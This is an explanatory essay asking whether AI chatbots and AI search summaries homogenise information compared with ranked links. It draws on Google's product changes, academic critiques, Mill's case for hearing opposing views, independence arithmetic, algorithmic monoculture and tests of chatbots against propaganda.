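# One answer or many links: do AI chatbots narrow the range of information people see?

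## What changes when a search tool writes an answer instead of listing links?

A web search engine responds to a question with ranked results, an ordered list of links to separate sources. Since late 2022, chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT have become an alternative, replying to the same question with a few paragraphs of prose. They use a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict, and so generate, text. An AI answer is any text that a language model writes in reply to a question, whether in a chatbot or at the top of a search page.

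Critics worry that a single written answer makes disputed matters look settled, and that a society relying on such answers will draw on a narrower range of information. Defenders reply that most people never read far down a list of links, and that a good answer may bring together more than they would have found alone. Much of this disagreement depends on who chooses among the sources and how much of that selection the reader can see.

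### One question, three systems

Take the question "is nuclear power safe?", on which regulators, industry bodies and campaign groups all publish and often disagree.

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a question. Google divides this process into crawling, indexing and serving. In crawling, programs follow links and download the pages they find. In indexing, Google analyses each page and stores it in a database. An older Google account compares the web to a library with billions of books and no central filing system. The index is the catalogue, which records each page's keywords and freshness. In serving, Google matches the question against the index and ranks the matching pages for display, using factors such as the reader's location and device. Google doesn't accept payment for a higher ranking, though it sells the advertisements that appear alongside the results.

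The hard part is ranking thousands of pages about reactor safety. Early search engines looked for the pages whose words best matched the query. As MacKenzie (2025) recounts in *The Future of Search*, spammers exploited this by filling their sites with popular search terms in the same colour as the background. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, used links instead. Their algorithm, PageRank, treats a link to a page rather like a citation of a scientific paper. Each page divides its own score among the pages it links to. For example, a page with a score of 6 and three outgoing links passes 2 to each, less a fixed deduction. A link from a well-regarded page therefore counts for more than a link from an obscure one. Since every score depends on other scores, the computer starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

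PageRank is now one of many signals. Another that MacKenzie mentions is whether people who click a link come straight back to the results, which suggests the page disappointed them. Neither signal measures whether a page is right about reactors, or whether the top ten pages disagree.

A search engine makes the first selection, and the reader has little means of checking it. Sarah T. Roberts, who directs the Center for Critical Internet Inquiry at UCLA, says in Michigan Public's *Ask AI or just Google it?* (2026) that the workings of Google's ranking have long been "by design, inscrutable to end users". The reader then chooses among the results. The list might put an international nuclear agency above an encyclopaedia article, a campaign group and a newspaper feature. The reader sees the publisher, the title and a line or two of text before clicking, opens whichever pages look useful, and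 decides whom to believe when two of them conflict. This takes time, and many readers will stop after one page, but the other results are still on the screen.

A chatbot that answers from its training alone has no list of links to show. In pre-training, as MacKenzie describes it, developers give the model huge amounts of text, usually from the internet, and have it repeatedly predict the next word. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's billions of parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. Developers then refine the model, in part through preference training, which makes it more likely to give answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly.

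Training produces a very large set of numbers. The model can reproduce some passages word for word, but it has no separate file for either the nuclear agency's page or the campaign group's. When the question about nuclear power comes in, the program computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The developer chose the training text months earlier, and training blended it, so nobody chooses among sources when the program writes the answer.

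When a chatbot answers a question about nuclear power from its training data alone, the reader can't see which source each claim came from. Asking for references only partly solves this, because the model generates titles and authors the same way it generates the rest of the text, and some of them may not exist. The answer also can't cover a reactor incident that happened after training ended. Unlike a list of links, though, a chatbot can take follow-up questions, such as what the best case against nuclear power is or where specialists disagree most. Follow-up questions mainly help readers who already suspect that something is missing.

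The third system combines the other two. Retrieval means fetching web pages and giving them to the model before it writes, so that the answer can draw on and cite them. Google uses retrieval in AI Overviews, which are summaries above the ordinary search results, and in AI Mode, a chatbot-like form of search with its own page. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces at length the description Google published in November 2026 of how both products choose their links.

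An AI Overview starts from the same ranked results that the reader would otherwise have received. The system checks that they are relevant to the query and passes snippets from them to the model. The model may also run related searches, which Google's engineers call "query fan-out". For the nuclear question, it might search for deaths per unit of electricity, waste storage and the Chernobyl accident, none of which the reader named. The model then writes a response from what it has found, and the system links to pages that support it. At the display stage, the system weighs relevance and quality against a clear layout and, in Google's words, "a diverse set of helpful sources".

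Fan-out could widen the answer, since it reaches pages that the original wording would have missed. But the search tool now decides which pages to open, which passages to take from them, how much weight each deserves, and how to word the conclusion, all of which the reader used to decide after seeing the list. The reader can follow links to check a sentence, which is much more than the unaided chatbot offers. However, Google describes these links as going to pages that support what the answer contains, and doesn't mention showing the reader pages that the model received but did not use. If the model received a dissenting report on waste storage and left it out, the reader would not find it by checking every citation.

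Carolina Milanesi, a technology analyst quoted by Michigan Public, says that with a list of results, "I feel that I'm in control as to which answer I take". She expects AI search to give her less of that feeling of control.

### From ten links to one answer

Search companies began giving direct answers well before language models could write them. From 2014, Google placed featured snippets above some results. Each showed a short passage from a single web page, with the page's name and a link. Voice assistants such as Siri, which Apple put on the iPhone in 2011, and Alexa, which Amazon released in 2014, give one reply because a list of ten links is of little use when read aloud. Google's own speaker often read out a featured snippet and named the site it came from. Anyone who asked such a device about nuclear power was therefore already hearing from only one source. An AI answer differs from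 a snippet because it merges several sources into new wording instead of quoting one identifiable source.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, at first without access to the web. Microsoft added a chatbot that could search the web to Bing, its search engine, in February 2023, and Google began public tests of AI answers in search that May. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative Experience Gains "Supportive" Links In About This Result* (2023) reports that Google soon added AI-written descriptions of some of the websites behind an answer. Google released AI Overviews to the American public in May 2024, and OpenAI added full web search to ChatGPT that October.

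AI Mode followed in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers. According to PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing trade publication, Google opened it to all adult users in the United States in May 2025, launched it in Britain in July, and offered it in more than 200 countries and territories by October.

### Google's redesign of May 2026

On 19 May 2026, at its annual developer conference, Google announced what it called the biggest upgrade to its search box in over 25 years. Some coverage gave the impression that the list of links was finished. In *Google Shifts to AI Search, Heralding Major Change*, Schneid (2026) wrote that "instead of the classic list of blue links" Google would now also generate a page with an AI summary, and quoted a headline from the news site TechCrunch, "Google Search as you know it is over."

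Google's announcement, *A new era for AI Search*, suggests a smaller change. Google made a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the default within AI Mode that day, but it did not make AI Mode the default form of search. The new search box expands to hold long questions, suggests ways of phrasing them, and accepts images, files, videos and browser tabs as well as text. Google promised that people would still get "a range of results". A Google spokesperson told Brooker (2026), in *What Google's expanded AI features mean for publishers*, that AI Mode "is not the default experience in Search" and that a standard text search still leads to the results page, including its blue links.

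The links remain, but not necessarily near the top of the page. TechRadar's *This new search box does not mean that you'll only get AI* (2026) notes that users cannot opt out of the new box and that the classic results will probably sit beneath any AI Overview. Google also announced that users can type a follow-up question directly under an Overview, which takes them to AI Mode. Someone who searches for "is nuclear power safe?" may therefore see a summary with ranked results below it. If they then ask "what about the waste?" in the box under the summary, they get a conversational reply with links in and around it. Brooker quotes one search consultant who called this follow-up step the real trap for publishers, who fear losing clicks. Another, Lily Ray, expected AI Mode to become the default once it earns Google as much from advertising as ordinary search does.

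That had not happened by the end of November 2026, though Google kept making its AI summaries more prominent. In August, Kerns (2026) reported in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* that some Overviews on desktop now opened at full length, with the follow-up box already showing. Before that, the box appeared only after a click on "Show more". A longer summary pushes the ranked results further down the page.

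Other changes favoured the sources. In October Google announced clearer links and more context about sources (Budaraju, 2026, *More ways to connect with the web from Search*). Links within the text would appear higher up in answers more often, and a section labelled "Dive Deeper" would show further articles with pictures (Li, 2026, *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links*). The rollout began on 24 November (Keverenge, 2026, *Google gives publishers more visibility in AI Mode*). The "Dive Deeper" articles come below the answer, so readers reach them after Google's synthesis. Also in November, Google turned the AI Mode button on its home page into a switch that moves the page back and forth between ordinary search and AI Mode (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*).

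### How many people use AI answers

Google said in May 2026 that AI Mode had more than one billion monthly users, a year after its general release in the United States, and that queries had more than doubled every quarter. AI Overviews reached over 2.5 billion people a month, according to figures from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported by Schneid. That number is unsurprisingly larger, because Overviews appear without anyone asking for them. The AI Mode figure does not separate people who set out to use a chatbot from people who arrived through a follow-up question, and it also counts people who used it only once in the month.

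OpenAI passed one billion active users in July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI, said ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion by early November, in an interview summarised in Schwartz's *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026). He added that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" had reached roughly one-fifth of Google's volume. OpenAI did not explain how it compared the two, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, and the result depends heavily on which conversations count as search-like.

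Google search use has continued to grow alongside chatbots. In October 2026, Pichai said Google's search queries were growing at their fastest yearly rate in five years and credited the company's AI investments, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). He also said that Gemini, Google's separate chatbot app, had one billion users.

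## What exactly is the argument that chatbots homogenise information?

To homogenise information is to reduce its variety. Critics who accuse chatbots of doing this usually concentrate on one or two steps of a longer argument, which runs as follows:

1. Many questions have several defensible answers.
2. A chatbot gives one answer.
3. The form and tone of that answer make the matter look settled.
4. Readers do not look further.
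5. Many people use the same few systems.
6. So the range of views in circulation shrinks.

The first premise is about the questions people ask. "How tall is Mount Fuji?" has one right answer, but the answer to "Is nuclear power safe?" depends on what a person compares it with and how much risk they will accept. The claims about the single answer and its tone are about design, because developers influence how many positions a chatbot sets out and how confidently it writes, and could change both. Whether readers look further and which systems they use depend on their behaviour, but design affects these too. For example, when Google puts an AI Overview above its search results, people read it without having chosen to use a chatbot.

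Researchers can test most of these steps. They can count the positions in real chatbot answers to disputed questions, and if chatbots regularly set out several, the claim that they give only one is wrong. They could also give one group a chatbot answer and another a list of sources with the same facts, then ask both groups how settled the matter seems. Records of clicks and follow-up questions can show whether readers look beyond the first answer, and usage figures can show whether people rely on only a few systems. The opening premise is harder to refute by measurement because calling an answer "defensible" is a judgement, though people can still dispute how many everyday questions the premise covers.

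Even if every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow without two further assumptions. The first is that people who ask the same question get much the same answer. If a chatbot told a third of its users that nuclear power is safe, a third that safety depends on the regulator, and a third that it is unsafe, each user would get one view, but all three views would stay in circulation. The second assumption is that people used to come across more views. If most people read only the top search result, replacing that page with an AI answer may change very little.

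The phrase "one answer" is also ambiguous. A chatbot writes one text, but that text may describe three positions, more than a reader would get from opening a single one-sided page.

### From direct answers to the machine expert

The worry is older than ChatGPT. Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2020), in *The dilemma of the direct answer*, described how search engines had moved from compiling sources that match a query towards acting as a kind of oracle, which recommends a single source or extracts an answer from it. They accepted that people seem to prefer direct answers. Their "dilemma" is that satisfying this preference has greater drawbacks for both users and developers than it first appears. Direct answers were then mostly featured snippets and replies from voice assistants.

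A year later, four researchers at Google, Donald Metzler, Yi Tay, Dara Bahri and Marc Najork, proposed going much further in *Rethinking Search*. They treated the ranked list as a sign of weakness because it leaves the user with the tiring job of choosing among possible answers. They wanted a language model that would respond as a human expert does. This was a research proposal, not a plan for a Google product.

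Chirag Shah, who studies how people look for information, and the linguist Emily Bender, both at the University of Washington, replied to the proposal in *Situating Search* (2022). They acknowledged that the proposal did not call for one view on every question. Its list of a dozen unsolved problems included treating diverse perspectives fairly and citing sources, and it suggested a range of answers for "controversial" queries. They objected that finding an answer is only one of the things people do when they search. Sometimes people want to learn what information exists, or to work out what to ask.

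One of their examples is a person who types "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The matching pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and some predatory organisations. A list of results lets the person see these different kinds of help and who is offering each. A chatbot might blend a few of the pages into a paragraph and link to one or two, so the person can't form their own picture of what is available. They lose sight of practical options, which can happen even when no controversial opinions are involved. The same applies to another of the examples, a question about the best mattress, where the right choice depends on who will sleep on it.

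Shah and Bender also argue that an answer sounds more final than a set of links. In 2021, someone who asked Google for the ugliest language in India received a snippet naming Kannada, which tens of millions of people speak. A person would probably have challenged the assumption that some language must be the ugliest, but Google answered as if it were true. Search engines can therefore also make an answer seem more final than it is, by placing one sentence above their links.

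They want a search tool that helps people tell sources apart, and adding more viewpoints would not satisfy them. They say that a reader who learns that a disagreement exists still needs to know how much support each side has and what kinds of sources back it. A system that sets a fringe claim beside a well-supported one simply because the two conflict repeats the journalist's error of false balance.

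Their case for the older kind of search has limits. They accept that a direct answer suits simple lookups. In a 2022 interview with UW News, Shah said that most people don't know how to do their own research, and take it to mean typing in keywords and clicking on whatever confirms their biases. If that is right, a list of links offers variety that many readers never use.

### An objection that does not depend on mistakes

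Much of the 2022 paper concerns language models that make things up, and a defender could reply that better models will make fewer errors. But Bender's (2024) lecture slides, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, argue that even a search chatbot that was always right would be a bad tool, because receiving "the answer" cuts short the work of refining a question, comparing what different sources contribute and learning where each source stands. This objection is strongest when people will have to defend or act on their own judgement, and has little force when they only want a train time.

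Shah and Bender developed the point in *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), arguing that a little effort, which they call "friction", can be good for searchers because it lets them question the process and change or withdraw what they asked. A single response removes much of that friction. By then chatbots could cite web pages, but Shah and Bender thought a chat interface would probably still discourage people from opening the sources, because it puts an appealing summary first. Shah had earlier written in the World Economic Forum's *Using AI to search the web* that users may lack the motivation or skill to check an answer, or may not realise that it needs checking.

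These were predictions about behaviour. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* says that user studies would be needed to establish when, and how often, people click through to check. It also describes a study in which the extra effort of working through a list of links kept some people from finding what they needed. Researchers asked 89 adults with varying levels of health literacy to find a clinical trial that met certain criteria. A third of those with low health literacy succeeded with help from a conversational program, and none of them did with an ordinary search engine alone.

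### From one reader to a whole society

Shah and Bender focus mostly on the individual searcher. Nora Lindemann, who studies chatbots as search engines, is more concerned with what happens to knowledge, and uses the term "sealed knowledges". James Hartree Law, in *James Hartree Law's quick takes*, a series of short forum posts, explains the term using questions that have more than one meaningful answer. When a chatbot gives one of these answers, the others still exist, but the reader has no way to reach them.

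Lindemann's plural "knowledges" reflects the view that knowledge belongs to particular people in particular situations, while information is what remains when someone breaks that knowledge down to pass it on. This account of Lindemann's view comes from the media scholar Axel Bruns's notes on a conference talk, which appear in *Understanding the Relationality of LLMs in Online Search* (Bruns, 2025). A reactor engineer and a person living beside a waste store know different things about nuclear safety, partly because their situations differ. An AI answer may include facts from both but lose that difference by stating them all in the same impersonal voice.

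Bruns records that Lindemann also warned in the talk that language models may reproduce dominant views, that their output may become input for later models, and that power will gather in the few companies that run search engines and AI systems. These warnings extend the argument from the narrow answer one person gets to a narrowing of what the public knows.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, take that step in more detail. They use the term "careless speech" for answers to factual questions that look authoritative but have at least one of seven faults. Some of the faults are plain errors, such as invented facts or references that don't support the text. Others can occur even when every sentence in the answer is true. The answer may rely on a single school of thought where there is a well-established debate, for instance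 by treating Western philosophy as the whole of philosophy. It may also leave out context that the reader needs, or fail to say how uncertain the matter is.

In their account, language models homogenise information because they favour whatever appears most often in their training text. If millions of people ask these models about history, majority accounts will spread much further than minority ones, without anyone intending it. A model's refusal to discuss an atrocity can have a similar effect to leaving it out. Later models then learn from text that earlier models wrote, which would make the narrowing worse with each round.

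Wachter and colleagues use the Scots-language edition of Wikipedia to show how a mistake can spread. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote a large share of its entries, looking up words one at a time in a dictionary and keeping the English sentence structure. The entries made Scots look like English in a funny accent, and few people visited the pages to correct them. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots in January 2024, it also treated the language as accented English. The original mistake was human, and one case can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates a plausible way for a poor source in the training data to displace a living language in a chatbot's answers, even when much better sources exist elsewhere.

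Wachter and colleagues call the harm cumulative and hard to measure, which also makes their claim hard to refute. They fear both that knowledge will become more uniform and that society will lose its shared truths. These fears seem to conflict, since people who all receive the same answers will share many beliefs. They are consistent only if a shared truth means one that people have reached by testing and arguing over it, rather than a belief they have all copied from the same machine.

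In *From conflict to concealment*, Hejazi, Franch and colleagues examined how language models responded to culturally sensitive prompts between July 2024 and May 2025. They argue that the models smooth over conflict and ambiguity and present what is left as neutral. But targeted prompts easily brought the suppressed material back, so a reader who asks about disagreements may well find them. The argument that chatbots homogenise information therefore depends heavily on the premise that readers do not look further.

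### Chatbots as people to consult

In *Answer engines and other communication partners*, the sociologist Elena Esposito compares a chatbot with someone you might talk to, whereas the critics compare it with a list of links and find things missing. A search engine lets its user communicate with the people who wrote the pages it finds, while a chatbot user communicates with the chatbot itself, which produces a reply that no author wrote in that form. On this view, giving one answer is normal, since a doctor or a friend also gives one reply at a time, and people who want another opinion ask somebody else.

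On this reading, variety comes from having many tools to choose from. Esposito observes that AI tools have been multiplying and specialising, with separate products for medicine, law and finance. Perplexity, an AI search service, lets users restrict a search to academic databases, news outlets or discussion forums, and choose which company's model writes the answer. People also still use ordinary search when they care who said something and how it was worded. If most people behave this way, two premises of the argument are too simple: that everyone relies on the same few systems, and that readers stop at the first answer.

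A choice of products only helps if the products differ and people use the choice. Esposito describes the models on offer in Perplexity as basically comparable, and someone who reads an AI Overview has not chosen the AI that wrote it. The comparison with human advisers is also weaker here, because two doctors in different towns may disagree, whereas two people who ask the same chatbot are in effect consulting the same doctor.

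### Five kinds of homogenisation

Writers use "homogenisation" for at least five different changes, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. An invented case shows how they come apart. Suppose that ten arguments about the safety of nuclear power are in circulation in any given year, and that each year new arguments replace a few of the old ones. There are three chatbots. Each explains four arguments per answer, varies its selection from user to user and has its own favourites. Their users also read other things, and they come away knowing different arguments. Now change one feature at a time:

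| Where variety falls | What changes | What stays varied |
|---|---|---|
| Within an answer | Each answer explains one argument instead of four. | The argument still differs between users and between chatbots, so all ten reach somebody. |
| Across answers | Each chatbot gives all its users the same four arguments. | The three chatbots still make different selections, and their users go on to read different articles. |
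| Across systems | All three chatbots lose their favourites and draw evenly on the same ten arguments. | Each chatbot still gives different users different sets of four. |
| Across people | Most users follow the same link and remember only the argument on that page. | The chatbots' answers are as varied as before. |
| Over time | New arguments stop appearing, so the same ten circulate year after year. | In any single year, answers and readers differ as much as they used to. |

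Real cases will often combine several of these. For example, if every chatbot gives the same four arguments, people who rely on chatbots for everything will end up with the same information. We still need to check the combination in each case, because the numbered argument begins with variety within an answer and ends with variety across people and over time. Shah and Bender's eviction example concerns what one person can see in one answer, whereas Wachter and colleagues fear that majority accounts will crowd out minority ones over many answers and many years.

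Chatbots can widen the range of information each person sees while narrowing the range that users see as a group. Suppose every chatbot gives every user the same careful summary of four arguments about nuclear power, and most of those users would otherwise have read a page containing only one. Each of them now knows more than before. But if their separate pages had covered all ten arguments between them, the group no longer sees six of the ten.

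## When does it matter that people see several views?

If a group no longer sees six of ten arguments about nuclear power, it has lost something only if those six were worth hearing. Some may have been wrong or repeated the others. People who value variety usually want it for understanding or accuracy. Someone who has met the opposing arguments understands their own opinion better, and people can find errors by comparing sources that make different mistakes. Neither benefit applies to every question, and on some questions extra views do harm.

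### Mill's case for hearing the other side

The best-known defence of hearing opposing opinions comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), who gave four grounds for it:

- The opinion that people silence may be true.
- Even if it is mostly wrong, it often contains a part of the truth that the accepted opinion lacks.
- Even if the accepted opinion is the whole truth, people who never hear anyone contest it will hold it as a prejudice, without knowing the reasons for it.
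- In time they lose the meaning as well, and repeat words that no longer affect how they live.

Better chatbots would weaken the arguments from error and missing truths, because they would make fewer mistakes and leave less out. They would do little to weaken the arguments from prejudice and empty words. A person who reads a correct two-line answer about reactor safety every time they ask might still be unable to defend it to a neighbour who disagrees. Bender has a similar reason for objecting to a chatbot that is always right.

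Mill also thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and will argue for them as hard as they can, not only from their own teachers, who add refutations as they go. A chatbot might write that critics of nuclear power worry about waste, but a campaigner who has spent twenty years on waste storage would choose better evidence and know the usual reply. By this standard, a link to the campaigner's own page is more useful than a chatbot's summary of the campaigners' view, even if the summary is fair.

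But Mill also wanted a substitute for when no real opponents remain. He hoped teachers would find a way to confront learners with the difficulties of a question, as a dissenter eager to convert them would. A chatbot comes fairly close to this when a reader asks it to argue the opposite case as hard as it can, although it has no convictions and the reader has to think of asking.

Mill's argument only partly applies to chatbots. He was attacking governments and publics that stop people from speaking, and a chatbot that omits an argument leaves its author free to publish. But he also feared "the quiet suppression of half" of the truth, because he thought errors harden into prejudices when people attend to only one side. A chatbot's one-sided answer could have this effect if readers don't look further. Mill expected debate to benefit calmer bystanders rather than convert committed partisans,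 who may reject a truth more violently because their opponents proclaim it.

Mill made an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side and a student can learn the reasons from the proof. He also expected the number of undisputed truths to grow, and said that human well-being could almost be measured by it. In science, he still wanted people to know why the rival theory fails. Someone who believes the Earth goes round the Sun should be able to explain what is wrong with the older view. A single answer from a chatbot can teach people this if it gives the reasons along with the conclusion.

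### Why independent sources beat copies

The argument from accuracy is easier to put into numbers. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and a reader consults three sources and goes with the majority. Each source is right 70% of the time, and the sources err independently, so a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in another more likely.

All three are right 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of the time. Exactly two are right 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1% of the time. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single member.

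Now suppose that all three are copies of one source. They are always right or wrong together, so the majority is right only 70% of the time. Even if one of the three is independent, the figure is still 70%, because the two copies always form the majority.

With five independent sources, the figure rises to 83.7%. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that the chance of the majority being right approaches certainty as the number of independent voters grows, provided each voter is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Three independent sources that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

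Disagreement is useful too. The three independent sources all agree 37% of the time, and when they do, they are right in about 93% of cases. When they split two to one, the majority is right in only 70% of cases, so a reader who sees the split knows to be more careful. Copies of one source always agree, so their agreement adds no information. A single confident sentence that merges several sources may state the majority view correctly but leave out how divided the sources were.

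A list of links can also contain copies. If eight of ten news sites have rewritten the same agency report, a reader who opens all ten finds at most three independent accounts. Asking a second chatbot helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's, and similar models may make similar mistakes.

### One good source for everyone

A population can face a trade-off between accuracy and variety. In one hypothetical town, 1,000 people all rely on the same source, which is right 90% of the time. In a second town, 1,000 people each use a different source, and each source is right 80% of the time, independently of the others.

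| | One shared source, right 90% of the time | 1,000 separate sources, each right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people wrong per question | 100 | 200 |
| Nine questions in ten | Nobody is wrong | About 200 people are wrong |
| The tenth question | All 1,000 are wrong | About 200 people are wrong |
| If the town decides by majority vote | Wrong one time in ten | Almost never wrong |

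Someone who only wants to cook rice properly is better off in the first town. The second town does better when people have to decide together or notice a mistake, because its 200 mistaken residents live among 800 who can correct them. In the first town, nobody has heard a different answer.

Residents of the second town can also do better individually if they talk to each other. Someone who asks four others and follows the majority of the five will be right 94.2% of the time, more often than the shared source. If residents never share their answers, they have the higher error rate and little benefit to offset it.

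When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can destroy across a whole region. The tenth question in the table is a failure of that kind. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do damage even when nothing unusual goes wrong.

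In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest candidate left on its ranking.

Suppose the algorithm ranks Ann first, Carl second and Beth third, when Beth is better than Carl. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire Ann and Carl. If the firm that chooses second had used its own evaluators, they might have put Beth first. With an independent ranking, the second firm gets its own first choice unless its rival has already hired that person, whereas with a shared ranking it gets the second choice, along with any mistake in it.

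Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however good the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt whatever the other does, even though both firms would hire better people on average if both kept their evaluators. The proof assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better, on average, than its second. It also assumes that the firm that chooses second does better when its rival ranks less accurately.

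The loss from sharing an algorithm may be small. In one example with three candidates, the total value of the people hired was about 4% lower, and in another with three firms, the value per firm was 0.551 rather than 0.552. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and when the algorithm is much more accurate than the humans, everyone gains by using it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which puts a limit on the possible loss in a related kind of hiring market, concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

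Reading also differs from hiring because any number of people can read the same answer, whereas two firms can't hire the same person. The hiring result applies more naturally to people who gain by finding different things, such as reporters looking for neglected stories or scientists choosing what to study. If every researcher working on nuclear waste asks a chatbot for promising ideas and gets the same five, nobody tries a sixth. That could be a loss even if those five are better than any researcher's own list.

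### When an extra view misleads

Suppose that 97 of 100 specialists who have examined a treatment think it works, and three doubt it. An article that quotes one supporter and one doubter includes more viewpoints than one that quotes two supporters, but it gives readers a worse picture of what specialists think. Shah and Bender warned against this false balance, which gives positions similar weight when the evidence strongly favours one.

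The misleading article would score well on a simple count of viewpoints. A good answer would give the conclusion, how widely specialists accept it, the doubters' main objection, and why most other specialists reject that objection. This would meet much of what Mill asked for in science without implying that specialists are evenly divided.

However, whoever decides that the question is settled may be wrong. Mill's first argument against censorship, that the silenced opinion may be true, applies to an AI company or a search engine as much as to a Victorian censor. Where the evidence is lopsided, the risk of such a mistake is small and false balance is the greater danger. When specialists have only recently begun to study a question, early agreement may rest on a few studies that share the same flaw, so objectors deserve more space.

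### Lists that contain propaganda

On some topics, most of what is available is propaganda, so a ranked list may not offer the competing accounts that its defenders tend to assume. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a 2026 test by NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had pushed between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR put each question to six chatbots and four search engines.

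One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery. Russia had shelled it, and Kremlin-aligned accounts had blamed Ukraine. Every chatbot identified the false premise.

| What NPR collected | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 180 | 12 failed to challenge the false story (7%) |
| First pages of search results | 120 | 18 failed (15%) |
| AI summaries above search results | 62 | Most debunked the story, but they failed more often than the ordinary links |

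NPR counted a search page as a failure only if all its relevant links gave false information. So a page with one correction among several false reports passed, even though a hurried reader might have missed the correction. Chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time, which leaves roughly 30 answers that neither debunked it nor counted as failures.

The AI summaries differed greatly by company. Google showed an AI Overview for 27 of the 30 questions, and most of these were correct. Bing wrote a summary for fewer than half of the questions, and most of those failed. DuckDuckGo fell between the two. A summary that relies on a polluted results page may repeat what is on it, which would help explain why some summaries did worse than chatbots, but the test didn't examine the cause.

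Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the responses marked as failures still offered useful context and links. The point about rarity is fair, because the test covers people who have already come across a false story and ask about it in that story's terms. It can't be used to estimate the error rate for everyday searches. For these people, though, a single answer was more likely than a page of links to contain a view that contradicted the question.

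Chatbots still depend on someone having published a correction. Abu-Fadel also describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that chatbots can find debunks written in other languages. The reader then sees a view that their own search would probably have missed.

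Other NewsGuard audits make chatbots look less dependable. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots spread false claims twice as often as a year earlier. Companies had made them decline fewer prompts and had given them access to the web, which made them more useful for some questions but more likely to repeat falsehoods on others. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, also found differences between chatbots. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to answer, while ten Western ones failed 24% of the time.

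### When looking further makes people more wrong

Media literacy teachers often advise people who doubt a story to search for it. In five experiments between 2019 and 2021, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues found that searching online to evaluate a false story can make people more likely to believe it (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2023).

In the first experiment, about 3,000 Americans judged popular news articles within 48 hours of publication. The researchers encouraged a random half to search online before deciding. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and the researchers took their most common verdict as the truth. Searching made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to believe a false or misleading article, a relative rise of 19%.

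In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. Of those who had correctly called an article false or misleading, 17.6% switched to calling it true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it switched the other way. Mill warned that people who hold a correct opinion without knowing its grounds will give it up at the first semblance of an argument, and this may describe some of the readers who gave up a correct judgment. Searching had a similar effect when other people judged the same articles months later, and in an experiment on stories about COVID-19.

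For the fifth experiment, volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded their search results. Among people looking up false articles, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those looking up true ones. The rise in false belief appeared among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This comparison can't prove that the results caused the belief, because people who see poor results may differ in other ways.

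Some readers got poor results because they searched for the article's exact headline or web address. Of those searches, 77% returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of the others. One article described an "engineered famine". Among searches containing "famine", 63% of those that also included "engineered" returned an unreliable site, compared with none of the rest. Reputable outlets had little reason to use the phrase, so searching for it led people to a data void, a topic with so few trustworthy pages that poor ones fill the results.

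These readers had opened more pages but learned less, because the pages were nearly copies of one another. AI answers may not remove the problem. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, collected Google results for a week in January 2026 and found that searches using the language of a conspiracy theory produced notably different AI summaries from neutral searches on the same topic.

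Searching also raised belief in true stories, by 7.2 points in the first experiment, especially when they came from little-known or low-quality outlets. Whether searching does more good than harm therefore depends on which stories people check. The fact-checkers often disagreed with each other, and when Aslett and colleagues kept only the false articles with a firmer verdict, the effect of searching on belief in them was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments.

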